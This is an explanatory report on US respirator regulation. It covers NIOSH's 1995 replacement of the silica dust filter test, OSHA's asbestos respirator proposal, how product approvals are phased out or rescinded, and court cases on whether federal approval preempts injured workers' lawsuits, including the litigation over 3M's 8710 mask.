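OSHA explained that it had required HEPA filters because they were a class in NIOSH's old approval rules. NIOSH replaced those rules in 1995, and OSHA now considers all filters approved under the new rules effective against very small particles. This explanation is incomplete, because OSHA also relied on the Los Alamos results in 1986. But those results were for older filters, so they are weak evidence against filters that have passed the newer tests.

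The change would leave less room for a poor fit. In air at ten times the PEL, a half mask keeps the wearer within the limit only if it lets in no more than 10% of the asbestos. A filter that just meets 95% efficiency uses up half of that allowance before any air leaks around the face, while one that stops 99.97% of particles uses almost none. The gap may be smaller in practice, because a filter may stop many asbestos fibres more easily than it stops NIOSH's test particles.

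Under the proposed text, employers still "must not select or use filtering facepiece respirators" (disposable masks) against asbestos. OSHA asked for comments on whether to lift this ban too, suggesting it might rest on outdated technology and certification data. Without the ban, and with the PEL at 0.1, an employer could generally use a disposable N95 in air with up to 1 fibre per cubic centimetre.

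OSHA estimated that about 37,500 employees in general industry and construction wear respirators against asbestos. It estimated that the proposal would save about $1.5 million a year, assuming half of them would switch from tight-fitting respirators to loose-fitting powered ones, which do not need fit tests. The estimate excluded any savings from cheaper filters. OSHA set 1 November 2025 as the deadline for comments on the proposal. Only a final rule would change which respirators employers may use.

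## What happens to existing approvals when the test is replaced?

In 1995 NIOSH replaced its approval tests for particle filters. The masks on the market and OSHA's exposure limits stayed the same, but NIOSH expected many of those masks to fail the new tests. The final rule, NIOSH's *Respiratory Protective Devices* (1995), let manufacturers keep selling the existing masks for three years and set no deadline for employers to stop using them.

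### The old silica dust test

Before 1995, most dust filters had to pass a silica dust test to be approved. A technician drew dusty air through the filter for 90 minutes, loading it with about 150 milligrams of silica, and then measured how much had got through. Hyatt, Pritchard and colleagues (1974) describe this method and its weaknesses in *Respiratory Studies for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health*. They worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, which was helping NIOSH develop better tests.

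The silica test made filters look more effective than they were. The dust was fairly coarse, so it was easy to catch. The air moved slowly, at 32 litres a minute for a mask with a single filter, and filters generally let less dust through at low speeds. Dust that built up on the filter also helped catch more dust, so a filter that leaked badly in the first few minutes could still do well over an hour and a half.

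The silica test was also poor at distinguishing between filters. In 1971 W.H. Revoir, of the manufacturer American Optical, published a comparison of three American and two British respirators. All five passed the silica test, with no significant difference between them. Britain tested with fine salt particles instead. The British filters let through at most 1.3% of these, while one of the American models let through 6% to 10%, above the British limit of 5% for its type. A test that every product passes gives buyers little help in choosing between products, and evaluators of AI models face the same problem.

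### What Los Alamos found in 1973

Hyatt and colleagues ran a salt test on about 1,900 replaceable dust filters of approved types, in 24 lots, using particles of about 0.6 micrometres. In 16 of the lots, less than 5% of the salt got through on average, but in the worst lot 42% did.

Single-use masks generally did worse. In a draft guide to choosing respirators, the Los Alamos team put the efficiency of these masks against salt at 75% to 90%, compared with 75% to 95% for masks with replaceable dust filters.

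The team also tested complete masks on a panel of 16 men with a wide range of face sizes. One was the 3M 8710, the mask that OSHA barred from asbestos work in 1986. On average, 12.5% of the salt got inside it, either through the filter or around the edge. That is a protection factor of 8, although employers were allowed to use the mask at up to ten times the exposure limit. The laboratory had proposed a maximum of 5% on average and 10% at worst, and the 8710 failed this standard on all 16 men.

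These percentages are uncertain. The team later found that its instrument overstated leakage, but the men's lungs kept at least 30% of the salt they inhaled, which made leakage look lower. Many workplace dusts are also coarser than the test salt, so the masks would have done better against them. But the team used the same type of instrument throughout, so measurement error is unlikely to explain why one lot let through 0.5% and another 42%.

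Storage in humid air made some filters much worse. After a week at nearly 100% humidity, one brand of charged wool filter let through 66% of the salt, up from 3.8%, while another went from 0.4% to only 1%. Manufacturers usually packed such filters in bulk without plastic wrapping.

In April 1973 the laboratory proposed that NIOSH approve dust filters with a salt test. *Respirator Filter Penetration Using Sodium Chloride Aerosol* (1970) had already described a salt test suitable for Bureau of Mines approvals.

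### Why the change took until 1995

In August 1987, NIOSH proposed new approval rules that would have changed much more than the filter tests. Manufacturers would have had to test respirators in real or simulated workplaces, but NIOSH had not published a method for doing so. NIOSH's contractor estimated that the rules would cost less than $100 million. Moran (1988), in *Personal Protective Equipment*, a column in an industrial hygiene journal, reports that commenters gave figures as high as $900 million and that the White House budget office ordered a fuller economic analysis.

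NIOSH received 271 comments and drafted a second version, *Revision of Tests and Requirements for Certification of Respiratory Protective Devices* (1989), which dropped the workplace tests. In it, the agency criticized its own approvals. It called the filter tests invalid for many current uses and suspected that some manufacturers had sent in "laboratory queens", samples prepared with unusual care. It also pointed out that many tests used only three samples. If half of a model's units were bad, all three samples would still pass one time in eight.

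The 1989 version did not take effect either. NIOSH then split the reform into parts and began with particle filters alone. It proposed this narrower rule in May 1994 and published the final version in June 1995.

Two other things probably helped. In the early 1990s researchers found that some approved models let through more than half of the particles of certain sizes. Hospitals also needed masks against tuberculosis. The only approved filter masks that met the government's 1994 guidelines had high-efficiency filters, and the disposable ones cost about $7 to $10 each. Of the 303 people and organisations that commented on the 1994 proposal, 222 were health-care workers or facilities.

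NIOSH had good evidence against the silica test long before replacing it. The delay after 1987 seems to have come more from the cost and breadth of the proposed reforms than from doubt about the test.

### The new filter tests

The new tests created nine filter classes, including the N95, by dividing filters into three series (N, R and P) with three efficiency levels each. N filters are for air without oil droplets, and NIOSH tests them with salt. It tests R and P filters with an oil that quickly weakens electrically charged fibres. The test ends for N and R filters once 200 milligrams of particles have reached the filter, but continues for P filters until efficiency stops falling.

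| | Old silica dust test | Salt test for an N95 |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | Fairly coarse silica dust | Salt of about the size that filters catch least well |
| Airflow through a single filter | 32 litres a minute | 85 litres a minute |
| Result that counts | Dust that got through over 90 minutes | Lowest efficiency at any point in the test |
| Preparation | None comparable | About 25 hours in warm, humid air |

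NIOSH now tests 20 filters, and all of them must pass. If one in ten filters of a model is bad, three samples would all pass 73% of the time, but 20 would all pass only 12% of the time.

Many commenters asked for a 90% class, which would have let more of the old filters qualify without changes. NIOSH refused because filtration is easier to control than whether workers wear their masks properly. The agency expected a significant number of existing dust masks to fail even at 90%.

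Manufacturers won other concessions. NIOSH raised its proposed caps on breathing resistance so manufacturers could use filter material already on the market. It also dropped a fit test it had planned to keep. Technicians often had to add charcoal to the mask for that test, so they were not testing the product workers would wear. NIOSH ended up with a much stricter test of the filter and no test of the seal, which mattered just as much to the wearer.

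### Three more years of sales

The new tests took effect on 10 July 1995. NIOSH used them for all new applications, but finished reviewing earlier ones under the old rules. Manufacturers could sell masks approved under the old tests until 10 July 1998. NIOSH had proposed two years, while several commenters wanted four. It chose three to get rid of the leaky masks reasonably soon without causing a shortage, at a time when employers were buying more than 110 million disposable respirators a year.

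The Code of Federal Regulations' *Scope and effective dates* limited the changes manufacturers could make to their old masks during those three years. NIOSH approved only changes it considered necessary for the wearer's health and safety. A manufacturer that wanted a cheaper strap or a more comfortable shape had to put the mask through the new tests.

The 1998 deadline applied only to the approval holder, and only to sales of the mask as an approved respirator. The holder could still sell the same mask without the NIOSH label, for instance in hardware shops for household dust. 3M voluntarily stopped selling the 8710 in the United States that year, but after 10 July it could not have sold the mask under its 1972 approval.

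Masks that manufacturers had already sold kept their approval. NIOSH left it to OSHA and the mine safety agency to decide whether these masks could still be used, and expected both to allow it. If they did, an employer could hand out old masks from its stock in 1999, even though the manufacturer could no longer sell identical ones as approved. NIOSH gave masks that passed the new tests a new series of approval numbers, so workers could tell them from the old ones.

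### When no replacement was ready

A three-year transition turned out to be too short for another kind of respirator, the closed-circuit escape respirator, which helps miners, sailors and railway workers get out of air that could quickly kill them. It removes carbon dioxide from the wearer's breath, adds oxygen and returns the air to the wearer. In 2012 the government introduced a new standard for these respirators, but let manufacturers make and sell models approved under the old one until 9 April 2015.

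By January 2015 NIOSH had approved only two new models, both small units for use outside mining. Manufacturers had submitted only a few designs, according to CDC's *Closed-Circuit Escape Respirators; Extension of Transition Period* (2015). Mining companies warned that they might have to stop work if they could not buy enough approved units.

The government first extended the deadline to six months after NIOSH approved the first new model in each of three categories, and later to one year after that approval. For example, NIOSH approved the first small unit for mines on 13 May 2015, so manufacturers could sell old ones until 13 May 2016. Employers could keep using the old units until the end of their service life.

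Manufacturers had been much better prepared for the change in filter tests. Suitable filter material was already on sale in 1995, and some existing masks could pass the new tests. By contrast, manufacturers had to improve the escape respirators.

Tying the deadline to the first approval prevents a shortage, but it also lets old models stay on sale indefinitely if no new one passes. One commenter wanted sales of old models to continue until six months after NIOSH had approved at least two new ones in a category, so that mines would have a choice. CDC rejected this because it would give the slower manufacturers less reason to hurry.

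### Revocation and voluntary rescission

NIOSH can also revoke a single product's approval "for cause". The examples in section 84.34 of its rules are misuse of the approval label, misleading advertising and poor quality control, which all concern the manufacturer's conduct. A company that makes exactly the mask NIOSH approved and advertises it honestly has done none of these, even if scientists later discover that the mask works badly.

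The causes "include, but are not limited to" these examples, so NIOSH could argue that strong new evidence of danger is also a cause, though a manufacturer could reply that it had done everything the approval required. In 1995, NIOSH had essentially the same power under the old rules and knew that some approved models leaked badly, but it phased them out instead of using that power.

A manufacturer can also give up an approval voluntarily. In June 2025 NIOSH rescinded 95 approvals at 3M's request (NIOSH, *Effective Immediately*, 2025). From 30 June, nobody could use, make, assemble, sell or distribute respirators with those approval numbers. NIOSH gave no reason for the request and referred users to 3M. AIHA's *NIOSH Announces Latest Voluntary Rescissions of Respirator Approvals* (2025) reports further rescissions, covering 896 models from 3M, 134 from 3M Scott Fire & Safety, 16 from Interspiro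 and one from another company.

Some of these may be old products that few people still used. But an employer that had them in stock had to replace them immediately. In this respect, users were less protected when a manufacturer withdrew a product than manufacturers were when NIOSH replaced a test.

| How the approval ends | Can the manufacturer keep selling the product as approved? | Can employers use what they already have? |
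|---|---|---|
| New filter tests (1995) | For three years | Yes, as far as NIOSH is concerned |
| New escape respirator standard (2012) | For three years, later extended for three categories | Yes, until the end of its service life |
| Revocation for cause | No | Not where OSHA requires an approved respirator |
| Voluntary rescission | No | No |

Revocation best protects people already using a dangerous product, because NIOSH can revoke an approval against the manufacturer's wishes and employers then have to stop using the product. However, revocation is mainly designed for misconduct. Rescission works just as quickly, but only if the manufacturer asks for it. A phase-out protects future buyers and gives manufacturers time to redesign their products and sell their remaining stock.

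A phase-out can also help current users by preventing a shortage. A miner is safer with an old escape respirator than with none, and a mask that stops 80% of fine dust is better than no mask. This argument weakens once better products are plentiful. By July 1998, manufacturers had had three years to introduce masks that passed the new tests. A deadline for using the old masks, perhaps a year later, would have given employers time to use up most of their disposable ones and protected workers whose employers had stockpiled leaky masks.

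## Does federal approval stop injured workers from suing the manufacturer?

In the early 2000s, workers filed hundreds of thousands of claims against respirator manufacturers, many of them over masks that had passed the old silica dust test. The manufacturers' broadest defence was preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, including state-law claims for damages. If a judge accepts that defence, the claim ends before a jury considers whether the mask was defective. OSHA now rejects preemption for respirators, and the federal judge in *McFadden v. 3M* rejected it in 2015. But the argument is stronger than those rejections suggest, because the Supreme Court has accepted a very similar one for generic drugs.

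### The manufacturers' argument

Schwartz and Silverman (2012), in *Preemption*, make the case for the manufacturers. Both are lawyers who act for industry. Their main argument has five steps:

1. OSHA requires employers to use NIOSH-approved respirators.
2. NIOSH approves a particular design and label, and under section 84.35 the manufacturer may not change either without permission.
3. A worker who sues over the design or the label has to argue that it should have been different.
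4. The manufacturer could not have made that change to an approved mask on its own, so it could not have obeyed both state law and the federal rule.
5. Under the US Constitution, federal law prevails when the two conflict, so the court must dismiss the claim.

The argument treats an award of damages as a kind of rule, because a company that expects to lose the same case again must change its product or keep paying, even though the jury does not order it to redesign the mask. The Supreme Court has accepted that damages claims can disrupt federal regulation as much as state statutes do.

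Lawyers call this impossibility preemption. A related argument is that state claims would obstruct the federal agency's goals. NIOSH has to balance filtration against ease of breathing, and a jury might upset that balance because it sees the sick worker whose filter let dust through but not the workers who would have taken off a thicker mask.

Schwartz and Silverman accept that workers could still sue over manufacturing defects, masks that NIOSH had not approved and features that neither agency regulates. Preemption would also be limited to the workplace, because OSHA's rules apply only there. So someone sanding a floor at home could sue over a mask's design, while a factory worker with the same mask and illness could not.

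### What the Supreme Court decided about devices and drugs

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a similar argument about a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery during a heart procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had granted the catheter premarket approval, which requires the agency's most demanding review, and the manufacturer needed permission for changes affecting safety. The Court barred the patient's claims about the catheter's design and labelling.

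The ruling is a weaker precedent for respirators than it looks, because it relied on an express preemption clause in the medical device law. The clause bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court held that this included requirements imposed through damages claims.

Even with that clause, approval does not always protect the manufacturer. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed claims over a device sold through the FDA's less demanding 510(k) route, in which the agency mainly checks whether a device is equivalent to one already on sale. By 2015, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia had repeatedly relied on *Lohr* to reject preemption for Ethicon products sold through the same route.

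Federal law has no comparable clause expressly barring state lawsuits over prescription drugs, so the Court had to decide whether federal and state law conflicted. *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) concerned Wyeth's brand-name anti-nausea drug. Diana Levine lost her forearm after an injection and argued that the label should have warned more strongly against injecting the drug that way. The FDA had approved the label, but its rules let a brand-name manufacturer strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterwards. The Court ruled for Levine because Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law.

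Two years later, in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Court reached the opposite result for generic drugs. A generic drug must carry the same label as its brand-name equivalent, so its manufacturer cannot strengthen a warning on its own. The patients argued that the companies could have asked the FDA for help changing the label. The Court held that this was not enough, because the test was whether the companies could have made the change without the agency's permission.

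*Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this reasoning to claims about a drug's design. Karen Bartlett suffered a severe skin reaction to a generic painkiller, and a jury awarded her about $21 million. The manufacturer could not change the drug's active ingredient or its label. An appeals court had said the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because a company can almost always avoid a conflict by leaving the market, so impossibility would hardly ever be a defence.

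| Product | Express preemption clause? | Could the manufacturer make the change without prior permission? | Could the claim go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device with premarket approval (*Riegel*) | Yes | No | No |
| Brand-name drug label (*Wyeth*) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generic drug label (*Mensing*) | No | No | No |
| Generic drug design (*Bartlett*) | No | No | No |
| NIOSH-approved respirator | None covering product claims, on OSHA's reading | No | Disputed |

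The three drug cases therefore depended on whether the manufacturer could act without permission, although the express clause decided *Riegel*. Under any system of fixed approval, the more tightly the regulator controls changes, the stronger the manufacturer's argument that injured people should not be able to sue.

### How respirators differ from generic drugs

Schwartz and Silverman group respirators with generic drugs. A respirator manufacturer that decides its warning is too weak cannot strengthen it on the approved label until NIOSH agrees. Under *Mensing*, it doesn't matter that the manufacturer could have applied for permission.

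A generic drug manufacturer has to copy another company's product, but a respirator manufacturer designs its own mask and drafts its own instructions, which NIOSH then checks against minimum requirements. No federal rule prevented the company from submitting a better mask, so a worker can argue that it should have.

A federal appeals court rejected this kind of argument in *Yates v. Ortho-McNeil-Janssen* (2015), a case about a brand-name contraceptive patch, because it was unwilling to guess whether the FDA would have approved a different patch. The guess is often easier with respirators, because NIOSH publishes its tests and a mask only has to meet the stated minimums. A worker who says that an N95 should have had a more efficient filter can point to approved masks that have one. The case for preemption would be stronger if the worker said that the company should have combined an air tank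 and a filter in one unit, because NIOSH's current rules do not allow the agency to approve such a unit.

A manufacturer may also sell a mask without NIOSH approval if it does not use the NIOSH label, whereas it may not sell an unapproved generic drug. This difference probably matters less, because employers generally have to provide approved respirators, which would shut an unapproved mask out of most of the market, and under *Bartlett* a manufacturer does not have to leave the market to avoid a conflict.

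The strongest point for workers is section 4(b)(4) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, under which nothing in the Act shall "enlarge or diminish or affect in any other manner" the common-law rights, duties or liabilities of employers and employees over work-related injuries and diseases. Lawyers call this a savings clause because it preserves existing claims.

A federal appeals court held in *Pedraza v. Shell Oil* (1991) that the clause also preserves suits against outside suppliers. A manufacturer can object that the clause mentions only employers and employees, but the person suing is usually an employee. In a letter on chemical labels (published in OSHA 2011), the Labor Department's chief lawyer, Patricia Smith, noted that while Congress was considering the Act, the department's lawyer at the time had said it would not affect "private tort actions". She added that the Act gives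 injured workers no federal right to compensation, so Congress is unlikely to have meant to take away the state claims they already had.

The savings clause makes preemption harder to establish, but it may not defeat a manufacturer's claim that it could not comply with both federal and state law. Schwartz and Silverman cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court applied ordinary conflict rules despite a savings clause in the car safety law. Smith also accepted that a state could not penalise a company for doing exactly what a federal standard required.

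Schwartz and Silverman also argue that the Act contains an express preemption clause. Under section 18, a state that wants its own workplace safety standard on an issue OSHA already regulates must submit a plan for approval. They would extend this to damages claims, just as the Court in *Riegel* read state "requirements" to include them. In her 2011 letter, Smith had read section 18 as covering only laws and regulations that a state enacts. Her reading fits the procedure better, because a state cannot submit a future jury verdict to OSHA for approval.

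### The letter of 2008 and its reversal

In May 2008, ISEA, the manufacturers' association, asked OSHA whether federal law preempted claims against ISEA's members. OSHA's acting head, Thomas Stohler, replied on 31 December, three weeks before a new president took office. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Letter May Be Big Help to Respirator Manufacturers* printed long extracts from his reply.

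Stohler agreed with the industry. He wrote that NIOSH had carefully weighed the risks and benefits of respirator designs and labels, and that letting juries enforce their own views "would directly conflict with OSHA's mandate" that employers use approved masks. He also feared that inconsistent verdicts would disrupt supply. ISEA's president, Daniel Shipp, called the letter a big deal but said nobody could know its effect until a judge considered it.

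In March 2009 the president of the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, asked the Labor Department to reconsider the 2008 letter. The Supreme Court decided *Wyeth* the same month, and in May President Obama told agencies to review the legal basis for their claims of preemption. On 3 February 2010, thirteen months after the letter was issued, a Labor Department lawyer, Deborah Greenfield, withdrew it. She wrote that it had not taken full account of the case law, and that nothing in the Act or the respirator rules indicated an intention to preempt state claims. She relied heavily on the savings clause.

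Schwartz and Silverman call the reversal political and argue that courts should give little weight to such a sudden change. But the 2008 letter had itself departed from the department's earlier statements. Edwards (2013), in *American Tort Reform Association v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, cites three letters from 1992 to 2007 in which OSHA officials treated injury claims as a matter for state law. Greenfield was therefore returning to the department's usual view. Stohler had not reversed a specific ruling, though, because none of the three letters was about respirator design.

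Edwards wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington, in a case about OSHA's rule on chemical labels. Both sides agreed that OSHA had no authority to decide what the Act preempts. A judge may find OSHA's opinion persuasive if it is well reasoned, but does not have to follow it. So Stohler's letter could not have given manufacturers immunity, and Greenfield's could not guarantee that workers' claims would survive.

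### What happened in *McFadden* and similar cases

Stanley McFadden worked around silica dust from August 1973 to June 1985. His employer gave him respirators made by 3M and Mine Safety Appliances (MSA). He developed lung disease, blamed the respirators and sued both companies in Missouri. MSA asked the court to dismiss the claims against it, comparing its respirator to the approved device in *Riegel*.

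In *McFadden v. 3M Company*, Jackson (2015) rejected MSA's preemption argument, finding that an approval process does not preempt state claims merely because the manufacturer needs permission for changes. The medical device law had an express preemption clause, whereas the Occupational Safety and Health Act had a broad savings clause. She added that workplace regulation is so extensive that MSA's argument would eliminate nearly every state claim.

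Jackson was right to distinguish *Riegel*, but she did not discuss *Mensing* or *Bartlett*, in which the Supreme Court found preemption without an express clause. Her statement that preemption comes from the wording of a statute is hard to reconcile with those cases. MSA had relied mainly on the comparison with medical devices and, according to Jackson, had not analysed the specific respirator standards. A manufacturer that analysed those standards and relied on *Mensing* might do better before another judge. Jackson's order came from a trial court, so other courts do not have to follow it.

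Even if a preemption defence based on the approvals for MSA's Dustfoe 66 respirator had succeeded, it would have been hard to apply to use after 30 June 1975, when those approvals expired. McFadden's exposure ended ten years later.

The West Virginia Supreme Court considered a very similar approval system in *Davis v. Eagle Coal and Dock Company* (Maynard, 2006). Miners with silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust, sued the manufacturer of machines that drill into mine roofs. The machines had built-in dust collectors, which the federal mine safety agency tested and certified. As with respirators, the manufacturer could not change any feature without approval. The trial judge accepted that it would be impossible to obey both federal law and a jury's verdict, but the state supreme court disagreed.

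Maynard reasoned that a collector that meets a stricter state standard also meets the looser federal one. He pointed out that the federal mine safety law expressly allows stricter state standards, and he wanted manufacturers to keep improving on the federal minimum. His reasoning does not fully answer the manufacturer's argument, because a better collector might pass every federal test and still be unlawful to sell as certified until the agency approved the change. He wrote five years before *Mensing*, which made the need for that approval much more important.

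Courts in other cases have disagreed about whether OSHA standards block claims against manufacturers. In *Lindsey v. Caterpillar*, the family of a worker killed when a tractor rolled over sued the tractor's manufacturer. The trial judge found that the claim conflicted with an OSHA standard on rollover protection, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the claim proceed in 2007. In *Gonzalez v. Ideal Tile* (2005), the New Jersey Supreme Court barred a claim that a forklift should have had an extra warning device. It relied on a federal agency's view that extra devices should not be used if they created more danger than they prevented. Smith's letter also mentions two unpublished state rulings that found claims about chemical warnings preempted, both of which she considered wrong.

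*Gonzalez* suggests that a respirator manufacturer could argue more narrowly that the worker's proposed design would break a particular rule, rather than relying on approval as a whole. For example, the proposed filter might catch more dust but exceed NIOSH's cap on breathing resistance. This argument would not help much against a claim that a modern N95 seals badly, because NIOSH does not test the seal.

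### Should compliance bar liability?

Manufacturers also asked Congress for protection. The Respirator Access Assurance Act, a 2005 bill that did not become law, would have barred most suits over approved respirators. According to ISHN, workers could have sued only if they proved both that the manufacturer knew its product was defective and that the product did not meet NIOSH standards. The bill also covered masks that the Bureau of Mines had approved before 1972.

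The industry's case was partly about cost. Six manufacturers backed the bill through the Coalition for Breathing Safety, which counted 326,215 claims against five of its members between 2000 and 2004. 3M faced more than 408,000 claims over its disposable masks and had paid nearly $300 million to resolve about 300,000 of them, or roughly $1,000 each. *The Respirator Access Assurance Act* (2005), a commentary in Mealey's Tort Reform Update supporting the bill, cites the claims as one reason a major manufacturer had stopped selling disposable respirators to industry.

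The coalition said many claimants had no real signs of illness and had sued dozens of companies at once. Schwartz and Silverman describe the respirator manufacturers as solvent bystanders, pursued because the companies that sold the asbestos had gone bankrupt. They cite a coalition estimate that US respirator manufacturers spent 90% of their net income from respirators on litigation in 2004, but the coalition also said none of them faced bankruptcy. In 2008 ISEA still cited just over 325,000 claims since 2000, which suggests that the surge had largely ended by 2004 or that ISEA was repeating the older count.

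If many claims were baseless, Congress could have required better medical evidence before a worker sued. That would have screened out claims from people who were not ill while still allowing sick workers to sue.

In *Respirators to the Rescue*, Schwartz, Silverman and Appel argue on more principled grounds that compliance with federal design and labelling standards should rule out liability unless the particular mask had a manufacturing defect. American law is already lenient towards volunteers who rescue strangers, because fear of being sued might stop them from helping. Schwartz and his co-authors think that respirator manufacturers also reduce harm that somebody else has caused, and that society should encourage them.

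The comparison is limited because a rescuer often has seconds to act and usually gains nothing, while a manufacturer has months to test a mask and sells it for profit. Leniency toward rescuers may also end if they knowingly leave someone worse off. A poor mask can leave a worker worse off if he trusts it and stays in dusty air he would otherwise have left.

A Minnesota lawyer who had sued 3M called the bill "ridiculous" because it would have treated a mask as safe for passing tests that were too weak. He argued that the tests used before 1995 could not show whether disposable masks stopped the smallest particles. 3M's lawyers strongly disputed this and said that the 8710 mask was highly effective when workers used it properly.

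NIOSH's own criticism of the old tests supports the lawyer's point. The bill would still have protected masks approved under those tests. It would have protected a manufacturer that knew its mask leaked badly, as long as the mask met NIOSH's standards, which would have given the manufacturer less reason to improve the mask or warn customers.

Schwartz and Silverman offer courts a more limited option that does not depend on preemption. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law, generally treats compliance with safety rules as relevant but not decisive. But its commentary allows a court to find that a compliant product was not defective if the standard is recent, addresses the exact issue in dispute and came from a thorough, expert process.

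Respirators meet these conditions only in part. A manufacturer sued in 2000 over the efficiency of a new N95 filter could have cited a recent federal test of that feature. The same argument would have been weak for a mask approved under the old silica test, and it would not work against a claim about the seal. Under the commentary, manufacturers therefore get more protection when regulators keep their tests up to date, whereas blanket immunity would protect them equally even if the tests were outdated.

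Manufacturers of approved masks can also win without any special protection. Schwartz and Silverman (2016), in *Category Liability*, describe two Mississippi cases in which former jackhammer workers, or their families, blamed a Moldex N95 for silica-related illness. Their experts said users could not check the mask's seal properly, and suggested a reusable rubber mask as a safer design. The N95 cost about $1 and the rubber mask $25 to $30.

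In 2015 Judge Dal Williamson ruled for Moldex before trial. Mississippi law required the workers to identify a feasible safer design that kept the product's usefulness, and he considered a reusable rubber mask a different product. By his reasoning, the workers needed to show how Moldex could have made a better disposable mask. This requirement protects useful products from being driven off the market, but it can leave a worker without a claim if the main problem is that disposable masks in general do not seal well enough.

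### The current law

NIOSH approval does not automatically stop a worker from suing the manufacturer in an ordinary workplace case. In April 2026, OSHA still listed the February 2010 letter among its interpretations. Judges decide for themselves whether a particular claim conflicts with federal law, and manufacturers can still rely on *Mensing* and *Bartlett*.

Congress has granted immunity in one situation. In 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it extended a law protecting suppliers of emergency medical products to include NIOSH-approved respirators. The protection applies only if the health secretary has made those respirators a priority in a declared public health emergency, and it excludes wilful misconduct. It does not cover a manufacturer whose mask a foundry worker wore against silica dust. That manufacturer may have to defend the mask at trial, where it can offer the approval as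 evidence that the design was safe.

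## If a suit goes ahead, how much does approval count?

At trial, a certificate of approval is generally only evidence, and the jury may still find an approved respirator defective. Some states presume that an approved product was not defective, but the injured person can rebut that presumption.

### Breaking a safety rule and obeying one

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* sets out the general rule in section 4 of its volume on products liability. A product that does not comply with an applicable safety regulation is defective with respect to the risks the regulation is meant to reduce. If the product complies, the jury should take that into account but may still find a defect. Compliance counts for less than noncompliance because safety regulations usually set a minimum, and a careful company might reasonably do more.

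Wisconsin gives manufacturers more help. Under section 895.047 of its statutes, a manufacturer can offer evidence that "at the time of sale" its product complied in material respects with standards or specifications that a government agency had adopted or approved. The court then presumes the product was not defective unless the claimant produces enough evidence to the contrary.

Section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code creates a similar presumption for products that need federal approval before sale. A claimant can rebut it by showing that the approval process was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information connected to the injury. NIOSH's own criticisms of its old filter tests would help show that the process was inadequate.

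These presumptions give manufacturers limited protection. A claimant would have to prove a defect even without them, and the same evidence will often rebut the presumption. Wisconsin's presumption also applies only to strict liability, so a claimant can bring a negligence claim over the same mask without facing it.

The phrase "at the time of sale" may help manufacturers more. A Wisconsin court would compare a mask sold in 1975 with that year's standards, even though OSHA cut the asbestos limit in 1986.

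### An approved mask that missed its specification

In the door factory case, Judge William Conley of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin had to apply the state's presumption to the 3M 8710. In June 2018 he ruled on two workers' claims together, in *Kilty v. Weyerhaeuser* and *Spatz, Scott v. Weyerhaeuser Company et al*. Elvira Kilty and Herbert Spatz had both worked with asbestos door cores and died of mesothelioma. Their families argued that the 8710 had not protected them properly. 3M asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial.

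The families first argued that 3M could not use the presumption because its masks had not complied with the federal rules. Conley disagreed, reasoning that the presumption would be almost worthless if a manufacturer had to prove full compliance before relying on it. He found it enough that the government had set requirements and had issued and reissued a certificate on evidence that 3M met them. But the families could still use their evidence of non-compliance to rebut the presumption.

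That evidence was mostly about breathing resistance, measured as the drop in air pressure across the mask. 3M's internal memos suggested that resistance was too high in many 8710s at the end of the silica dust test. In September 1973 an employee wrote that the factory could not make filter material with an acceptable pressure drop. In October another described production as "out of control", but advised that the masks could be released while the company tried to meet the certified specifications again. The following March an employee warned that NIOSH might challenge the certification.

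NIOSH audited the mask in spring 1975 and also found it too hard to inhale through. The agency told 3M to "correct this immediately" by tightening quality control. 3M was still finding the problem in its own tests in 1977, a year before the factory stopped using asbestos.

3M replied that the memos were candid internal discussions, that changes in the government's test methods had affected its results, and that it was not clearly required to report internal tests to NIOSH. Conley left those disputes to a jury. He found the memos so powerful that he also declined to rule out punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant.

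### Was breathing resistance a matter of comfort or safety?

3M's main answer was that breathing resistance affects only comfort. If so, a mask that exceeded the limit would be unpleasant to wear but would stop just as much asbestos.

The families argued that a stiffer filter also makes a mask leak more, because the wearer has to suck harder to breathe and the extra suction pulls more unfiltered air through any gap at the edge. They cited an article by a 3M employee, who found that raising resistance from 5.6 to 19.6 millimetres of water increased leakage by as much as four times. A 2% leak could become about 8%, in a mask that was supposed to keep out at least 90% of the asbestos.

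They also pointed out that before the 1972 approval rules took effect, 3M had asked the government to raise the resistance limit from 15 millimetres to 20, and the government had refused. They added that 3M's own quality plan classed a failed resistance test as a Major A defect, the more serious of the two major classes.

Neither argument proves that excess resistance made the 8710 dangerous. Regulators may refuse to relax a limit just to keep respirators comfortable. 3M also had some evidence that it didn't. In a 1980 audit, a government chemist noted that the 8710 had failed a test of resistance to breathing out, but thought the slight excess "should not threaten the life or health of the user". Conley accepted that a jury might find this persuasive, though the audit came after the period in dispute.

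The same question would matter under section 4 of the Restatement. A mask that exceeded the resistance limit would be defective only with respect to the risks the limit was meant to reduce, so a court would have to decide whether leakage was one of them. NIOSH could have avoided much of the argument by stating the purpose of each limit when setting it.

### What the certificate proved

NIOSH knew from its 1975 audit that 8710s were failing to meet the resistance limit, but it left the approval in place. 3M could argue that the regulator had seen the fault and considered it tolerable. The families could argue that the approval was weak evidence about the masks actually sold, especially if NIOSH had not seen the worst of 3M's own results.

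Part of the problem was that 3M checked production with a test using an oily aerosol called DOP instead of the slow silica dust test, on the understanding that their results matched. NIOSH accepted the DOP test for production information but kept the silica test for its own decisions. In January 1975 a 3M employee concluded that the two tests did not correlate for pressure drop, a measure of breathing resistance. The DOP test could therefore show resistance improving while masks still failed the silica test, on which the approval was based.

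The families said that 3M should have told the government the correlation no longer held. Conley called this argument largely a "red herring" unless they could also show that the masks would have failed the silica test and that the failure was a material defect.

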